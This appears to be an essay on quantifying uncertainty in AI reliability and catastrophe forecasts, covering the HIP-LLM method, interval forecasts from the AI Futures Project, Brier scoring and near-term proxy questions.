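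The method has three levels. The lowest level consists of narrow subjects, such as basic Python programming and data analysis in Python, which together make up the coding domain. The domains together make up the model's overall work. Subjects in the same domain share prior assumptions, so results in one subject affect the estimate for another, especially if the other has few test results. Results in one domain don't affect the estimates for other domains. The method then weights each subject and domain by how much people use it.

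An assessor has to say what they believed before the tests. HIP-LLM lets them give ranges for the four numbers that set these prior assumptions, and repeats the calculation across the ranges. This produces a lower and an upper curve, which show the lowest and highest probability that the model's true reliability is at or below each level.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. Their prior assumptions are equivalent to adding between one and three imaginary heads and between one and three imaginary tails. With two of each, the estimated chance of heads is 5/14, or 0.36. Across all combinations, it ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. They give 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out the most lopsided combinations. At a chance of heads of one half, the lower and upper curves give a probability of 71% to 95% that the coin favours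 tails, depending on the prior assumptions.

After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the same assumptions give an estimate between 0.300 and 0.302. The range narrows as evidence accumulates, but only because the assessor limited the prior assumptions in advance. A score based on outcomes could not get a forecaster to report this narrowing.

Separate ranges can also include beliefs the assessor never held. In one example, an assessor thinks a model's reliability at reasoning tasks is between 0.8 and 0.9. The researchers translate this into 8 to 18 imaginary successes and 2 to 4 imaginary failures. Those ranges include 8 successes with 4 failures, which implies a reliability of 0.67. We had the same problem when we combined the two experts' forecasts step by step.

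The researchers applied HIP-LLM to four models, using two coding and two reading benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model got right on its first attempt.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Python (MBPP) | 44.0 | 47.1 | 45.0 | 44.7 |
| Data analysis in Python (DS-1000) | 49.0 | 42.0 | 49.3 | 48.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions on passages (BoolQ) | 89.0 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
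| School reading exams (RACE-H) | 82.0 | 55.2 | 84.0 | 85.9 |

How people use a model can matter more than the prior assumptions. Suppose these percentages are exact, and 90% of GPT-4o's reading tasks resemble BoolQ while the rest resemble RACE-H. GPT-4o would then get 87% of them right and have a 26% chance of completing ten in a row without a failure. With the proportions reversed, it would get 59% right and have only a 0.5% chance of completing ten in a row. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change would reduce accuracy only from 89% to 85%.

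GPT-4o's score on the reading exams is suspicious because the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 27 points higher. A fault in the test or the marking could explain the gap, and no range of prior assumptions would cover such a fault. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept that their results depend on the chosen definition of failure and the marking process. They also assume that each task starts in a fresh session and exclude agents that carry memory between tasks. These restrictions make the method harder to apply to a release decision, since a serious attack would probably involve long sequences of connected tasks.

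### Who is uncertain in "35–65%"?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They work with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The range could mean that the authors' individual probabilities run from 35% to 65%, or that each author thinks the evidence supports nothing more specific than that range.

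Disagreement is the likelier explanation, though the prediction's wording fits both explanations. The group's members usually give separate, precise forecasts. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and treated Eli Lifland's forecast separately. A reader commented on the project's blog that Kokotajlo had changed his probability of expert-beating AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. Someone whose belief was a range thirty points wide would have little reason to make a two-point change.

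The difference matters to a government that would take emergency measures only if the chance is at least 50%. If the authors disagree, officials can ask what divides them and whose past forecasts were better. After 2027, officials can also score each author's forecast. If the event happens, the Brier loss is 0.1225 for a forecast of 65% and 0.4225 for a forecast of 35%. If every author instead holds the whole range, officials have no dispute to resolve and must choose a decision rule.

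A range of disagreement also depends on who takes part. A seventh author at 20% would widen it to 20–65% without any change in the evidence. The range can be too narrow if everyone relies on the same source. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest influence was a report by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. An error in that estimate would shift all the authors' forecasts in the same direction.

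The update's methods also differ in their central dates for an earlier milestone, an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. Those dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. If each author published a probability and any range they would put around it, readers could tell these sources of uncertainty apart.

### Forecasts that outcomes may never test

We will be able to check the 35–65% forecast fairly soon, although people may argue about what counts as "virtually all tasks". Forecasts of catastrophes are harder to check. If the developer releases the model and a year passes without a disaster, that favours a probability of 0.6% over one of 12% by only 1.13 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 25 similar releases without a disaster, and by then both models and attackers would have changed.

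Acting on a forecast can also prevent anyone from testing it. If a high estimate leads the developer to withhold the model, nobody learns whether the disaster would have happened. Only forecasts low enough to permit a release get scored, so a forecaster can avoid being scored by giving a high one. Conditional forecasts also go unscored when their condition isn't met. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown when they predict the arrival of AI that can replace the best AI researchers, so such a slowdown would leave their forecast unscored.

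Scoring gives forecasters no incentive to report their true probability of human extinction, because they can receive a score only if extinction does not happen. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* expects a loss of (1 − *p*)*r*², which is lowest at *r* = 0. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore report zero risk, whatever they believe.

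### Nearer questions

Forecasters can instead answer questions that resolve within months and bear on one step of the scenario. For the developer's release, such questions could include:

1. How many attempts to misuse the model for this kind of attack will the developer's monitoring detect in the next six months?
2. What percentage of a fixed set of attacks will get past the safeguards in next month's outside test?
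3. How large an effect will an uplift study find on a harmless version of the task?

The answers are numbers, so the interval score applies. A forecaster should also say in advance how each result would change the probabilities in the scenario. For example, if a good test result would lead them to lower their upper probability of getting past the safeguards to 0.15, that result would settle the release decision.

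Questions that resolve sooner have already exposed errors in forecasts of AI progress. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues now estimate from METR's report that the speedup is at least that large. If that is right, the forecast had a Brier loss of more than 0.92, and in less than three months the forecasters had good reason to look for a fault in the model.

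Questions about AI progress can point in different directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who relied on only one of these measures would have been misled about the other.

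Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year at only 5%. A good record on elections is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI, so the questions that resolve sooner should also be about AI.

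Language models now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Alexander, but most steps in a risk scenario are conditional. Models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to see how often each result follows.

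The same approach could test probability intervals directly. If a forecaster gives an event in the game a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, replaying the game a thousand times would give an estimate of the true probability, and the interval could be scored like an interval for any other quantity. This would help test whether a model gives sensible intervals when it has little evidence, although skill in a game may not carry over to attacks that nobody has yet attempted.
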